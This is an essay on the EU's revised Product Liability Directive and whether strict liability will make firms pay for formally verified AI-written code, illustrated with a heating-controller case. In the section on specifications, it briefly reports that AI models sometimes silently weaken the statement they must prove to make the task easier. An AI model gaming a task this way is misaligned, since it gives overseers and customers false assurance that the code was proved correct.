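# Whether Strict Liability for Software Defects Will Create Demand for Verifiable AI-Written Code

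## Who pays for software defects, and what it means to verify code

Software liability law determines who bears the loss when a program fails and harms someone. For most of the history of commercial software, users have borne it. The European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024), better known as the revised Product Liability Directive, instead makes software producers pay for certain harms that their defective products cause, even if nobody can show that the producer was careless. The new rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law, also titled *Liability for defective products*.

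AI systems meanwhile write a growing share of the world's code, and they can now prove mathematical facts about it. Firms that have to pay for defects might also pay for evidence that their code is sound, such as proofs, records of where the code came from, or careful human review. If enough firms did, AI developers might train their models to write code that outsiders can check. No court has yet ruled under the new directive, so the evidence on whether this will happen is indirect: legal texts, economic models, past cases where defects became more expensive, experiments and field measurements, and what insurers and buyers do today.

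### Why users have borne the cost

*The Economic Impacts of Inadequate Infrastructure for Software Testing* (2002), by the US standards agency NIST, estimated the cost of software errors to the American economy. The total was $59.5 billion a year, of which users paid 64% and developers 36%, according to IT World Canada's *Study*, a news report on the findings. The split is more telling than the total, which is long out of date, because most of the cost fell on people who had no hand in writing the code.

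A person harmed by a faulty program can seek compensation under several kinds of liability. Contractual liability arises when one party breaks a promise to another, and the contract can often cap what the injured party recovers. Liability for negligence doesn't depend on a contract, but the claimant normally has to prove that the defendant took less care than the law requires. Strict liability makes the producer compensate people for harm that a defective product causes, whether or not the producer was careless. Under the directive, the claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

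Software firms dealt with contract claims by licensing their programs "as is", under terms that they owe the buyer little or nothing if the program fails. American courts have allowed this since roughly the mid-1990s, according to The New Republic's *The Sad State of Software Liability Law*. One day in December 1993, for example, the construction firm Mortenson used a program from Timberline Software to prepare a bid for work at a Seattle hospital. The program gave the same error message 19 times that day, but Mortenson submitted the bid. It won the job, then discovered that its price was about $1.95 million too low. An internal memo later showed that Timberline had found a bug in the program months before the bid. The licence capped damages at the licence fee, and in 2000 Washington's highest court enforced that cap against Mortenson, even assuming the firm had never seen the terms (*M.A.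 Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software Corp.*, FindLaw).

A different problem with negligence claims is that nobody has settled what counts as careful programming. Kaner (1997) pointed out in *Software Liability* that the field had no agreed definition of competence in developing or testing software, and admitted not knowing how to make a product with zero defects. If good programmers also ship bugs, a bug alone is little evidence of carelessness. AI makes negligence even harder to judge. Khachaturov (2026) asks in *Reliable Software and Security Engineering with Unreliable Tools*, a Cambridge lecture, whether an engineer is negligent for missing a flaw in code that a model wrote, and leaves the question open.

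Even the existence of a defect can be hard to establish. Musser (2025), in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, cites a South Carolina case from 2012 about a baby monitor whose alarm failed, with a child's death as the alleged result. The claimants lost because their expert evidence on the software was too weak. Strict liability would not have rescued them, since it removes the need to prove fault and leaves the need to prove a defect. (The directive does ease that burden, partly by making firms disclose evidence.)

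In negligence cases, American courts generally refuse to compensate pure economic loss, meaning lost money that does not follow from injury, damaged property or destroyed data. Judges fear unlimited liability between strangers, and they expect parties to a contract to have negotiated remedies themselves. The rule varies by state, but most stand-alone software can do only financial harm, so Musser thinks the rule comes close to giving its makers immunity. In 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike disabled computers across many industries, at a cost of about $10 billion. The directive also excludes pure economic loss.

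### A heating controller in a frost

Suppose a firm sells a controller for home heating. An AI agent, a model that carries out a programming task largely by itself, writes an update, and the firm sends it to customers. During a frost, the heating fails and pipes burst in a private flat.

Something similar happened without AI in January 2016, when Nest thermostats stopped working in American homes during a cold spell. The company blamed a bug in a December update that had stayed hidden for about two weeks. In NDTV's *Nest Thermostat Glitch Leaves Users in the Cold*, a New York Times columnist describes waking to a crying baby and a drained thermostat, then finding that Nest's terms sent disputes to arbitration and ruled out lawsuits. HotHardware's *Nest Thermostats Knocked Offline During Dead of Winter Due to Software Bug* reports another user's complaint of frozen pipes in a home the family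 had just sold. As far as the law allowed, Nest's later *Terms of Service* (2020) capped the company's total liability, including for property damage, at twice what the customer had paid for the product or service in the previous 12 months, so a customer who had bought the thermostat two years earlier and paid nothing since would have been owed nothing.

The flat owner's chance of compensation therefore depends largely on which legal rule applies. Under contract law, terms like Nest's would leave the owner little to claim. In negligence, the owner would have to show what a careful firm would have done with the agent's update, and that this firm did less. Under strict liability, the owner would have to show that the controller was defective and that the defect caused the burst pipes, but the firm's diligence would mostly be irrelevant. The directive also stops the firm from excluding this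 liability in its terms. It would not compensate a café downstairs that only had to close for a day while the plumbers worked, because the café's loss is pure economic loss.

### Ways of gaining assurance

Before sending out the update, the firm could have used several methods to gain assurance, meaning grounds for believing that a program behaves as it should. These methods differ in how much they guarantee.

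Testing gives the weakest guarantee. The engineer runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the right answers. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, repeats Edsger Dijkstra's observation that tests can reveal bugs but can never establish that none remain. Fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of random inputs, has the same limitation.

In human review, another programmer reads the code. A good reader can notice that the code solves the wrong problem, which a test will miss if the person who wrote it shared the misunderstanding. But review produces only one person's opinion, and people tire. Khachaturov warns that a person who approves the output of a system that is nearly always right stops looking closely and becomes a "liability sponge" for errors they were unlikely to catch. Such a review is probably no better than a thorough set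 of tests.

Static analysis uses a program to examine code for particular kinds of error, such as division by zero, without running it. Because the program analyzes whole ranges of values at once, it can sometimes rule out a kind of error for every possible run. This approach also produces false alarms, and many commercial tools are designed to miss some errors so that they raise fewer of them.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification for every input the proof covers. A specification is a precise statement of what the program must do or must never do. With a tool such as Dafny, the programmer adds the specification and some hints to the code, and an automatic solver searches for the proof. With a proof assistant such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq, a person or an AI model writes the proof. A small program called the proof checker accepts it only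 if every step follows from the rules of logic, so the customer doesn't need to trust whoever wrote it. Verifiable code is code that comes with this kind of evidence, which an outsider can check by machine.

The strongest guarantee has seldom been the best value for money. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to verify. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) calculates that this was about half a working day per line of code. Donaldson reports that adding one feature later took the seL4 team about a person-year of re-verification, which would be a serious problem for a firm that updates its thermostats every month. Automatic solvers need less labour, but they are brittle. Engineers at Amazon Web Services have seen verified code stop verifying after small and apparently unrelated edits. Donaldson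 spent about twelve years on formal methods, then moved to fuzzing because it found real bugs in programs of millions of lines.

### A proof in miniature

The heating controller has a setpoint, the temperature it tries to reach. Whatever number the owner's phone sends, the setpoint should stay between 5 degrees, which protects the pipes, and 30. That sentence is the specification in words. As a formula, with x for the number that comes in, it reads:

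```
for every whole number x:   5 ≤ setpoint(x) ≤ 30
```

Here is an attempt at the function, with a slip in it:

```
setpoint(x):
    if x > 30, return 30
    if x < 0,  return 5
    otherwise, return x
```

A tester tries a normal request of 20 degrees, one that is far too high at 45, and one that is far too low at −10. The function correctly returns 20, 30 and 5, and the update ships. But the second line compares x with 0 when it should compare x with 5, so a request for 3 degrees gives a setpoint of 3 instead of 5.

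Random testing would probably miss this error as well. If x can be any of the 65,536 whole numbers that fit into two bytes of memory, only five of them (0 to 4) expose the error, and a thousand random tests will miss all five about 93% of the time. An experienced tester would find it by trying 4 and 5, on either side of the limit. A computer could also try all 65,536 values, but this is practical only because the function has a single small input. A function with four such inputs would have about 18 billion billion combinations, which would take more than five centuries to test at a billion per second.

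A proof covers all inputs at once. Once the second line is corrected to "if x < 5, return 5", there are three cases. If x is above 30, the function returns 30, which is in the range. If x is below 5, it returns 5, which is also in the range. Otherwise, x is already between 5 and 30, and the function returns x. These cases cover every x, so the formula always holds. The same argument fails for the faulty version because its last case establishes only that x is between 0 and 30. This does not imply that x is at least 5, so a proof checker would reject the step.

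A function that ignores the phone and always returns 5 would meet the specification, but the flat would stay at 5 degrees all winter. To rule it out, the specification needs a second clause stating that if x lies between 5 and 30, then setpoint(x) = x. Even then, the specification covers only one function, and keeping the pipes from freezing also depends on the pump, the sensor and the boiler. The Nest thermostats failed because their batteries ran flat, which could have happened even with a valid proof about setpoints.

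A proof is only as good as its specification. According to *Beyond Type-checking* (2026), a checked proof establishes correctness relative to the formal contract and its assumptions. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) calls a specification faithful if it accepts exactly the behaviour that the informal description allows. The specification gap is the difference between what has been proved and what users need or the law requires. AI can widen this gap. The blog post *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that models sometimes silently weaken the statement they have to prove, to make the job easier. In the *SWE-Proof* (2026) experiments, writing a correct specification was the bottleneck, more than writing the code or the proof. Nobody has formalised the legal standard of "the safety that a person is entitled to expect", so a product could carry a valid proof and still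 be legally defective.

A provenance record lists which person, model, tool and source produced each part of a program, and who approved it. A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a simpler record that lists a program's components in machine-readable form. For the faulty setpoint function, a provenance record could accurately identify the AI model that wrote "if x < 0" and the engineer who approved the line, but it would not show that the line is wrong.

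### From liability to the training of AI models

Kleppmann gives two reasons why firms have rarely paid for proofs. Users, and not developers, bear the cost of bugs; and even a developer who did bear it would have found verification too expensive. Liability works only on the first reason. For it to create demand for verifiable AI-written code, and for that demand to reach the companies that train the models, each of the following has to hold:

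1. Liability raises the firm's expected costs, roughly the chance of a claim multiplied by what the claim would cost. For harms outside the law, or victims who never sue, the increase is nil.
2. The firm responds with more assurance. It could also insure itself, raise its prices or leave the market.
3. The assurance it chooses is proof and not something cheaper. Khachaturov predicts that insurers will ask for SBOMs, audit trails and "proof of verification", but counts fuzzing logs as one form of the last, and these cost far less than a mathematical proof.
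4. AI can supply the proof at a price the firm will pay. In *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*, an AI agent took about four days over a 7,800-line proof comparable to one that had taken the author several months by hand. Donaldson dates the step change in such abilities to the models of late 2025.
5. Buyers' demand then shapes how developers train AI models. The technical means exist, because a proof checker's verdict can serve as a verifiable reward, a training signal that comes from an automatic check. Whether the makers of thermostats, or their insurers, buy enough to influence what an AI company trains for is much less clear.

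If the five claims were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true would be about one third.

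## Which harms and which firms the EU directive covers

The revised directive treats nearly all commercial software as a product, but it compensates only private individuals, and only for a few kinds of harm. Much business software will therefore rarely lead to a claim under it.

### Software, source code and open source

Article 4 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) defines a product as any movable item and expressly includes software. This ends an old dispute over whether a program could be a product. The articles do not define software. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026), a paper by seven law professors, describes this omission as deliberate.

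Recital 13 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), in the version finalised before publication, lists operating systems, firmware, computer programs, applications and AI systems. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret the articles. The directive covers software whether it sits on a device or runs in the cloud, and whatever its price, as long as the supplier acts in the course of a business.

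The directive still excludes services, and cloud programs can be hard to distinguish from services. The European Law Institute proposes to look at who actually uses the software, based on who chooses it, decides when it runs, enters the input and checks the output. Someone who uploads a photo of a mole to a skin-cancer app is using the app, so the app is a product. A patient whose hospital runs a scan through a diagnostic system receives a service from the hospital, although the system's developer can still be liable for the system. The institute calls its test tentative, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter. A digital service that a product needs to work, such as a server that tells a heating controller when to switch on, is easier to classify because it counts as a component of the product.

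Firms that write software only for themselves can be manufacturers too. In the *Veedfald* case of 2001, a hospital made a defective fluid for a patient at another hospital run by the same operator, and the Court of Justice applied product liability although nobody had sold the fluid. Article 4 now counts anyone who makes a product for their own use as a manufacturer. This could matter more as AI makes it cheap for a clinic or a transport company to write its own tools. However, the European Law Institute doubts whether *Veedfald* extends to software closely interwoven with a service.

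Recital 13 also excludes information from what counts as a product, and it treats "the mere source code of software", the text that programmers read and edit, as information. The sensible reading is that a person who prints a program in a textbook has published information, while a firm that sells a controller running the same program has sold a product. The recital doesn't define the boundary between the two, and many programs reach the customer as source code and run directly from it. A court would probably not let a vendor avoid liability by supplying its software as source code, because the same recital covers software however the vendor supplies it.

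The exemption for open-source software matters more in practice. Article 2 excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Putting code in a public repository does not by itself count as placing it on the market, and non-profit organisations are normally exempt. The exemption ends if the supplier charges for the software or collects personal data for anything beyond improving its security, compatibility or interoperability.

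It is unclear whether free software from a business qualifies. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, an Austrian practitioner's guide to the new rules, suspects that a free tool on a company's website would not. The same uncertainty applies to AI models that companies publish for anyone to download.

### Which losses count

Article 6 limits compensation to three types of harm. The first is death and personal injury, which includes psychological harm only if it is medically recognised.

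The second is damage to property. The main exceptions are the defective product itself and property used only for work. Property used for both work and private purposes is fully covered, even if the owner was working with it when the damage occurred.

The third group is the destruction or corruption of data. The rule for mixed use is reversed here, so data used even partly for work is excluded. If a faulty update ruins a laptop that a teacher uses at home and at school, the teacher can claim for the laptop, unless the update's maker also made it, but not for the lesson plans. The family photos on it qualify, although the teacher has probably suffered no material loss if a free backup exists. Data leaks don't count as destruction or corruption, so victims of a leak have to rely on data protection law.

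Liability within these groups can be large. The producer owes all material losses that follow from the harm, such as medical costs and lost income, and member states may not cap the amount. The directive also removes the old €500 deduction for property damage. A claim can arise up to ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. An insurer that has paid the victim can take over the claim against the producer. This could make claims more common than if victims had to pursue them alone, because insurers handle many similar losses and can afford experts.

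Companies, however, cannot claim for their own losses. Private individuals cannot claim for pure economic loss either. The European Law Institute gives the example of a person who loses money through flawed investment software. The construction firm Mortenson would therefore have had no claim under the directive for its mispriced hospital bid. Most of the losses from the CrowdStrike failure would also not have been covered, because they fell on businesses. Claims over payroll or accounting software will be rare for the same reason.

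In *Schriftliche Stellungnahme*, an opinion for the German parliament, Gerhard Wagner (2026) gives the example of a traffic accident caused by a defective product. The owner of a private car can claim under the directive, but the owner of a delivery van used only for business cannot. Wagner calls this "absurd" and would like national law to cover business property too. But Article 3 forbids member states to adopt stricter or looser rules unless the directive expressly allows it, and the Court of Justice struck down a French extension of this kind under the old directive.

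The van's owner can still sue under ordinary national law, and German courts have often awarded damages for business property since a 1968 case about vaccinated chickens. That claim depends on fault, so it matters whether the producer was careful. For most business software, then, the directive leaves the incentives created by negligence and contract law largely unchanged.

Nobody yet knows how many claims software will add. The German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), estimates that roughly 10,000 of some 752,000 court cases a year, or a little over 1%, concern product liability. The estimate is weak evidence about software, because it covers every kind of product and the government used it only to work out administrative costs, but it does suggest that claims start from a low base.

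### Who has to pay

An injured person's first claim is against the manufacturer. Under Article 4, the manufacturer can be the firm that developed the product, a firm that had someone else develop it, or a firm that only put its name on it. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the whole product defective and the manufacturer integrated it or agreed to its integration.

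If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, a company that stores and ships the goods is liable. A shop is liable only if no responsible firm in the EU can be identified and the shop fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month. The same rule can apply to an app store if it leads the average consumer to think that the app comes from the store itself.

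These firms are jointly liable, so the victim can demand the whole sum from any one of them. If a defective valve program causes €20,000 of damage, the victim can collect all of it from the device's manufacturer, which then has to recover what it can from the program's supplier. Under Article 12, the manufacturer loses this right of recourse if the supplier was a small firm when it put the program on the market and the manufacturer waived the right in their contract. According to recital 54, this rule is meant to protect innovation by small software firms. A supplier that benefits from the waiver has less reason to pay for proofs or careful review, while the manufacturer has more reason to demand them.

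Under Article 13, a firm remains fully liable even if an attacker exploits the vulnerability that makes its product defective. A court may reduce compensation if the victims were careless, for instance by ignoring an update that would have prevented the damage.

Article 15, which bans contract terms that limit or exclude liability, protects only the injured person, so businesses remain largely free to agree on who ultimately bears the loss.

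### The developer of an AI coding tool

An AI coding tool is itself a product, because recital 13 names AI systems and treats their providers as manufacturers. It is disputed whether the tool's developer has to pay when code the tool wrote causes harm.

The European Law Institute comes closest to an answer in a footnote. Under its test, a chatbot that turns a user's instructions into a requested output is a product that the user operates. In the institute's example, someone asks an AI to write firmware and installs it on hardware that is not purely for business use, and the firmware damages the hardware. The institute thinks this could produce a loss that the directive covers, though such cases may be few. The rule against compensating for damage to the defective product itself should not block the claim, because the defective product is the AI tool, not the hardware.

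To support this, the institute distinguishes between content that a system displays and content that it generates. In its example, a social media user posts a recipe for a horseradish poultice and mistypes the application time as eight hours instead of eight minutes. If the platform only displays the post and a reader's skin is injured, the post is information and the platform is not liable for it as a product. If the platform's AI generates the recipe, the injury comes from the way the system works, and the platform is liable as the manufacturer of a defective AI system. The same reasoning applies to code written by a model, because the system generates that too.

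Wagner takes the opposite view of chatbots. If a chatbot gives grossly wrong medical advice and a person falls ill, Wagner sees no product liability, because information is not a product. This follows the 2021 *Krone* case, in which the Court of Justice refused to hold a newspaper strictly liable for a harmful health tip. An AI company could make the same argument about code, because its tool delivers only source code, which recital 13 also classes as information.

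But Wagner's reasons apply much better to advice than to firmware. They concern content that communicates something to people, where a court has to weigh freedom of information against other rights, and Wagner thinks the concept of a product defect is badly suited to this. A heating program opens and closes a valve and communicates nothing to the owner of the flat. The institute's position is therefore more convincing for code that a user runs exactly as the tool delivered it, although the Court of Justice may disagree.

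The claim becomes much harder when another firm used the tool to make the software that caused the harm, as will usually be the case. The firm that had an AI agent write an update for its heating controllers chose the agent, told it what to do, decided when to run it and could check the result. Under the institute's criteria, the firm is the user of the tool and therefore the manufacturer of the update. Januschewsky, who builds software with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, expects the new rules to apply to anyone who supplies such software commercially.

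To hold the AI company liable as well, the owner of the flat would have to prove that the coding tool itself was defective. A single wrong comparison in one update would hardly be enough, since the institute accepts that software errors are largely unavoidable. The owner would have a stronger case if the tool regularly removed safety limits from heating programs. A notice telling users to check the output would not automatically protect the AI company from liability, because under recital 31 a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

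The owner would also have to show that the tool's defect caused the damage even though an engineer approved the update. The directive leaves causation mostly to national law, so the answer could differ between countries. The institute cites an earlier proposal to treat people's foreseeable reactions to software, including excessive trust in its output, as part of how the software operates. If courts accepted that, the engineer's hasty approval would not stop the tool's defect from counting as a cause of the burst pipe.

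More autonomous agents could change the analysis. If an AI company ran the agent, decided when to act and delivered finished updates that the customer installed without reading them, it would look more like a component supplier than a toolmaker. It would then be jointly liable with the controller firm, unless it could show that the defect came from that firm's instructions or design.

For now, the firm that ships the product is the likely defendant. After paying damages, it can seek a contribution from the AI company if that company is also liable for the same damage, but national law governs the details and the contract between the two firms may prevent this. AI developers will therefore probably face less pressure from injured people than from the customers who have to compensate them. Those customers may start to ask for better evidence about the code.

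### The heating controller with one fact changed

Suppose the controller first reaches the market in January 2027, the update arrives a month later, and the pipes burst in a flat where the owner lives. The owner can claim for the pipes, the floor and the furniture, but not for the controller. Small changes to these facts would change the result.

| Changed fact | Claim under the directive | Reason |
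|---|---|---|
| A company owns the premises and uses them as an office | None | Only natural persons can claim |
| A self-employed architect owns the office and uses it only for work | None | The property is exclusively for work |
| The architect works from the flat | Flat and furniture, but not client files on a soaked computer | Mixed-use property counts, mixed-use data does not |
| Nothing bursts, but the flat is too cold for a week of paid work | None | The lost income is pure economic loss |
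| The architect slips on the frozen leak and cannot work for a week | Lost income and medical costs | The income loss follows from an injury |
| The error is in an open-source library that volunteers maintain | Full claim against the controller firm, none against the volunteers | The exemption protects the volunteers, not the firm that uses their code |
| The error is in a component from a small software company | Full claim against either firm | The controller firm may have waived its right to recover the money |

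Recital 15 of the directive confirms that a manufacturer is liable for defects in non-commercial open-source code that it builds into its product. This applies whether an engineer or an AI agent chose the code. The manufacturer can't recover the loss from the volunteers who wrote the code, so it has a reason to check it.

The same bug in the office costs the firm nothing under the directive. A firm that sells mainly to companies would therefore have much less reason to buy a proof than one that sells the same controller to households, unless its customers require a proof or can sue it under other rules.

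### The start date and national law

The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, so it includes those that first reach the market on 9 December. A corrigendum of 7 May 2026 changed Article 2 to this wording, but the European Parliament's summary refers to products placed on the market after 9 December.

Older products stay under the 1985 directive. If the controller had been sold in November 2026 and received the faulty update in February 2027, the old rules would normally apply, and they allow a producer to defend itself by showing that the defect arose after the sale. The new rules would apply if the update amounted to a substantial modification, because the modified product counts as new. Where product safety law sets no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's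 first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard. Most bug fixes would not qualify. Exposure will therefore grow gradually as new products replace old ones, which takes a long time with heating systems. For an app that changes every week, it is far less clear when the old product ends and a new one begins.

A directive also needs national laws to carry it out, and member states had until 9 December 2026 to pass them. Germany met the deadline. The Bundestag voted on 8 October, as Hausding (2026) had announced in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, and the law appeared in the official gazette on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. The government's bill followed the directive closely, including on mixed-use property and source code.

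Austria was late. Its justice ministry's draft, which was meant to replace the 1988 act on 9 December, reached parliament on 23 October. The consultation closed on 12 November, but by 4 December, five days before the deadline, the government had still not introduced a bill.

A delay like this weakens victims' rights but doesn't remove them. Under settled case law of the Court of Justice, a directive binds the member states and cannot by itself impose duties on a private company. If a controller bought in Vienna in mid-December floods a flat before the new law is in force, the owner has to sue under the 1988 act. The Austrian court must interpret that act in line with the directive as far as its wording allows. It might therefore accept that stand-alone software is a product, but it could hardly ignore an express €500 deduction or invent new duties to disclose evidence. An owner who loses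 money because of the gap can seek compensation from the Austrian state in a second lawsuit. The same applies in any other member state that misses the deadline.

Parliament could also apply a late law retroactively from 9 December. Januschewsky advises Austrian software firms to prepare as if the new rules already applied, since the directive leaves the legislature little room to change them.

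## How proofs, records and reviews would count in an EU liability case

Suppose the owner of the flooded flat sues the controller firm for €30,000. The firm can offer the court a machine-checked proof about its setpoint function, a provenance record for the update, and a log of the engineer's review. The directive mentions none of these, and it has no safe harbour (a rule that protects a firm from liability if it followed a stated practice). The value of this evidence therefore depends on general rules about defects and proof. The directive's text settles some points, but others rest on legal commentary or only on inference.

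### Was the controller defective?

The court must decide under Article 7 of the European Union's directive whether the controller offered the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under recital 30, the court judges this by what the public at large may expect, not by what this particular owner hoped for. It considers all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, the other devices that customers will probably connect, and any failure of a product meant to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm.

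The list does not include the firm's diligence. Wagner (2024) notes in *Next Generation EU Product Liability* that the test applies to the product, not the firm's conduct, so a log showing that two engineers spent a day on the update is no defence if the update let the pipes freeze.

Courts may still consider how careful a manufacturer was when they decide whether a product is defective. An item has a manufacturing defect if it departs from the manufacturer's own specification, whether or not anyone could have prevented this. A design defect affects the whole series, so the court needs some standard for how safe the design should have been. Wagner argues that any workable standard has to weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it prevents, which is also how courts judge negligence. Germany's highest civil court does this, but France's highest court has refused to weigh risks against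 benefits for medicines. Santos Silva, Fairgrieve and colleagues compared thirteen European legal systems and describe the question as a long-running debate.

A coding error has features of both categories. The faulty line "if x < 0" departs from the firm's specification, like a manufacturing defect, but every copy of the update contains it, like a design defect. If courts focused on the departure, a written specification would help the owner, whose expert would only have to compare the code with it. A valid proof would help the firm, because it would rule out any departure from the part of the specification it covers.

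Even a valid proof can't settle whether the design was safe enough. Suppose the firm has corrected the function and proved that the setpoint never falls below 5 degrees. The temperature sensor is in a sheltered hallway, but the pipes run through an outside wall, so they freeze while the hallway stays at 5 degrees. The proof is still valid, but it covers only the property the firm chose to prove. A judge still has to decide what the public may expect of a heating controller in a frost.

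The firm might also argue that a controller that fails to heat performs badly but isn't unsafe. Bertolini (2025) draws this distinction in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament, arguing that diagnostic software that overlooks a lesion may perform inadequately without being unsafe. Wagner disagrees, arguing that a product is unsafe if its failure to work injures someone or damages property. The smoke-alarm rule supports Wagner, at least for a controller with a frost-protection function, because that function is meant to prevent damage.

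In countries where courts weigh costs, cheap AI proofs could change the result. Suppose the firm sells 100,000 controllers, the error bursts pipes in one flat in 10,000, and each flood costs €20,000, so the expected damage is €200,000. At the seL4 project's rate of half a working day per line, verifying 20,000 lines of controller code would take 10,000 working days, or €4 million at €400 a day. A court could reasonably conclude that nobody is entitled to expect that much verification. If an AI system could do the work for €20,000, a court would be much more likely to find the same controller defective. These figures are invented, and the conclusion is an inference from Wagner's account of the test. Under Article 7, a better product on the market doesn't by itself make an older one defective, so the owner would need more than a rival's verified controller to prove a defect.

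Complying with safety regulations doesn't guarantee that a firm will win either. Article 11 exempts a firm from liability if the defect is due to compliance with legal requirements, but recital 49 limits this to cases where compliance was precisely the reason for the defect. Wagner therefore thinks courts can still find a compliant product defective. Even if a regulator one day required proofs for heating controllers, supplying a proof would probably not be a complete defence.

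One lost case could also affect many others. Under recital 30, a court may find a product defective without examining it if it belongs to the same production series as a product already proven defective. The Court of Justice accepted similar reasoning in the *Boston Scientific* cases of 2015, which concerned implanted heart devices. Copies of a program are identical, so the rule should apply easily to software. A provenance record would help establish which versions contain the faulty line. This would help other owners of those versions, as well as helping the firm keep unaffected versions out of the dispute.

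### What the firm has to disclose

The owner of the flat has never seen the code, so the owner can request evidence under Article 9 after presenting enough facts to make the claim plausible. A plumber's report, the room temperatures stored on the owner's phone and similar complaints from other customers might be enough. The court must then order the firm to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate.

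Recital 42 of the European Union's text extends disclosure to documents the firm has to create by compiling or classifying evidence it already holds. The court can also require the evidence to be in a form that is easy to understand. For an AI-written update, the firm might have to hand over the code, the test results, the review comments and the instructions it gave the agent, along with a readable account of how they fit together. Trade secrets don't block disclosure, though the court can restrict who sees them. The firm may in turn request evidence from the owner, such as the settings the owner's phone sent.

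The agent's working logs may be unavailable as evidence if only the AI company has kept them. They may not be at the controller firm's disposal, and the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law.

Bertolini doubts that these rules will help claimants much. A claimant who lacks the technical information will find it hard to show that a claim is plausible, and a firm can hand over so much material that the claimant can't find the important parts. Proofs would reduce the second problem, though thousands of pages of AI-generated logs would add to it. With a proof, the claimant's expert could run the proof checker without reading the proof itself, then concentrate on whether the specification covers the right things.

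### Presumptions and how to rebut them

The burden of proof normally lies with the owner. But under Article 10, the court presumes that the controller was defective in any of these situations:

- The firm fails to disclose relevant evidence.
- The owner demonstrates that the controller breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent this kind of damage, which could include duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.
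- The owner demonstrates that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances.

The official example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. Heating that stops during a frost, hours after an update, might also qualify. If the defect is established and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. Burst pipes are typical of failed heating.

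A further presumption applies if, even after disclosure, the owner faces excessive difficulty proving the defect or the causal link, especially because of technical complexity. The owner then only has to show that the defect, or the causal link, is likely. Recital 48 lists machine learning as one source of complexity, and the owner can rely on the presumption without explaining how an AI system works. The recital concerns the product itself, so ordinary code might not count as complex merely because an AI model wrote it.

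Bertolini criticises this rule for leaving individual judges to decide what "excessive difficulties" and "likely" mean. A generous court could hold a firm liable when the claimant has fully proved only the damage, which would come close to liability without any defence. A cautious court could reject the same claim. The law firm Freshfields expects the new rules on disclosure and proof to favour claimants significantly. Bertolini is less sure, because the cost of litigation has long deterred people from bringing claims under the old directive.

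The firm may rebut every one of these presumptions, and here a proof is most useful. How much it achieves depends on how many explanations it rules out. Suppose that, on the owner's evidence, there is a 30% chance that the setpoint function caused the failure, a 30% chance that other software in the controller did, and a 10% chance that its hardware did. The remaining 30% is the chance that the boiler broke down for unrelated reasons. The controller is then to blame with a probability of 70%. A proof that rules out the setpoint function removes 30 points, so the controller accounts for 40 of the remaining 70, or 57%. The owner still has the better case. Proofs that ruled out all the controller's software would leave 10 points out of 40, or 25%, and the presumption would be hard to maintain. (The directive doesn't fix how much evidence a rebuttal needs, so a national court may demand more.)

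The calculation assumes that the proof covers the code running in the flat. A proof about source code in the firm's archive is of little use if the device ran a different version. A provenance record can link the installed update to the source that the firm verified. The review log is much weaker evidence, because the opposing expert can disagree with an engineer's note that the limits "look fine".

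### Whether keeping records is a risk

A firm's lawyers might advise it to write down as little as possible. If the review log contained the comment "no frost limit for requests between 0 and 4, fix later", the owner's expert would need no other evidence. A failed proof attempt that stopped at the same line would be almost as damaging.

If a firm withholds such a log, the court presumes the defect that the log would have helped to prove. But the firm has to disclose only evidence at its disposal. A firm that never attempted a proof has no failed attempt to disclose, and the directive contains no general duty to document how a program was developed. Under recital 46, however, the court also presumes a defect if the law requires a product to log information about its operation and the product can't do so.

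Keeping no records also weakens the firm's defence, because it has little evidence to rebut a presumption of defect based on an obvious malfunction. If disclosure produces almost nothing, the owner can more easily argue that proving the defect is excessively difficult.

Whether records help or harm the firm depends on what went wrong. If the boiler broke down, good records help the firm show that its controller did not cause the failure. If the update obviously stopped the heating, the firm will probably lose with or without an incriminating comment. Records do the most harm when a real defect is so well hidden that the owner could not show it was likely without them. Such cases should be rare for a firm that fixes the problems it finds, so keeping records is probably worthwhile for that firm, but it may not be for one that finds problems and ships anyway.

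Strict liability weakens one reason for firms to keep candid comments out of their records. In a negligence case, a comment showing that the engineer was in a hurry helps the claimant even if it reveals nothing about the code. Under the directive, haste alone does not prove that the software was defective. But the comment could still help businesses that sue over losses from the same update, because their claims depend on fault.

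### Updates and defects that arise later

Even if the controller was defective, the firm can avoid liability by proving one of the defences in Article 11. One defence applies if the defect probably did not exist when the firm put the product on the market. The controller was sound in January 2027 and the faulty update arrived in February, so this defence seems to apply.

Article 11 rules out this defence, however, if the defect is due to software within the manufacturer's control, including updates. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates, itself or through another firm, so nearly every connected device stays under its maker's control for years. A proof that the January version was safe wouldn't help the controller firm. Each update would need a new proof, or at least a check that the old one still holds.

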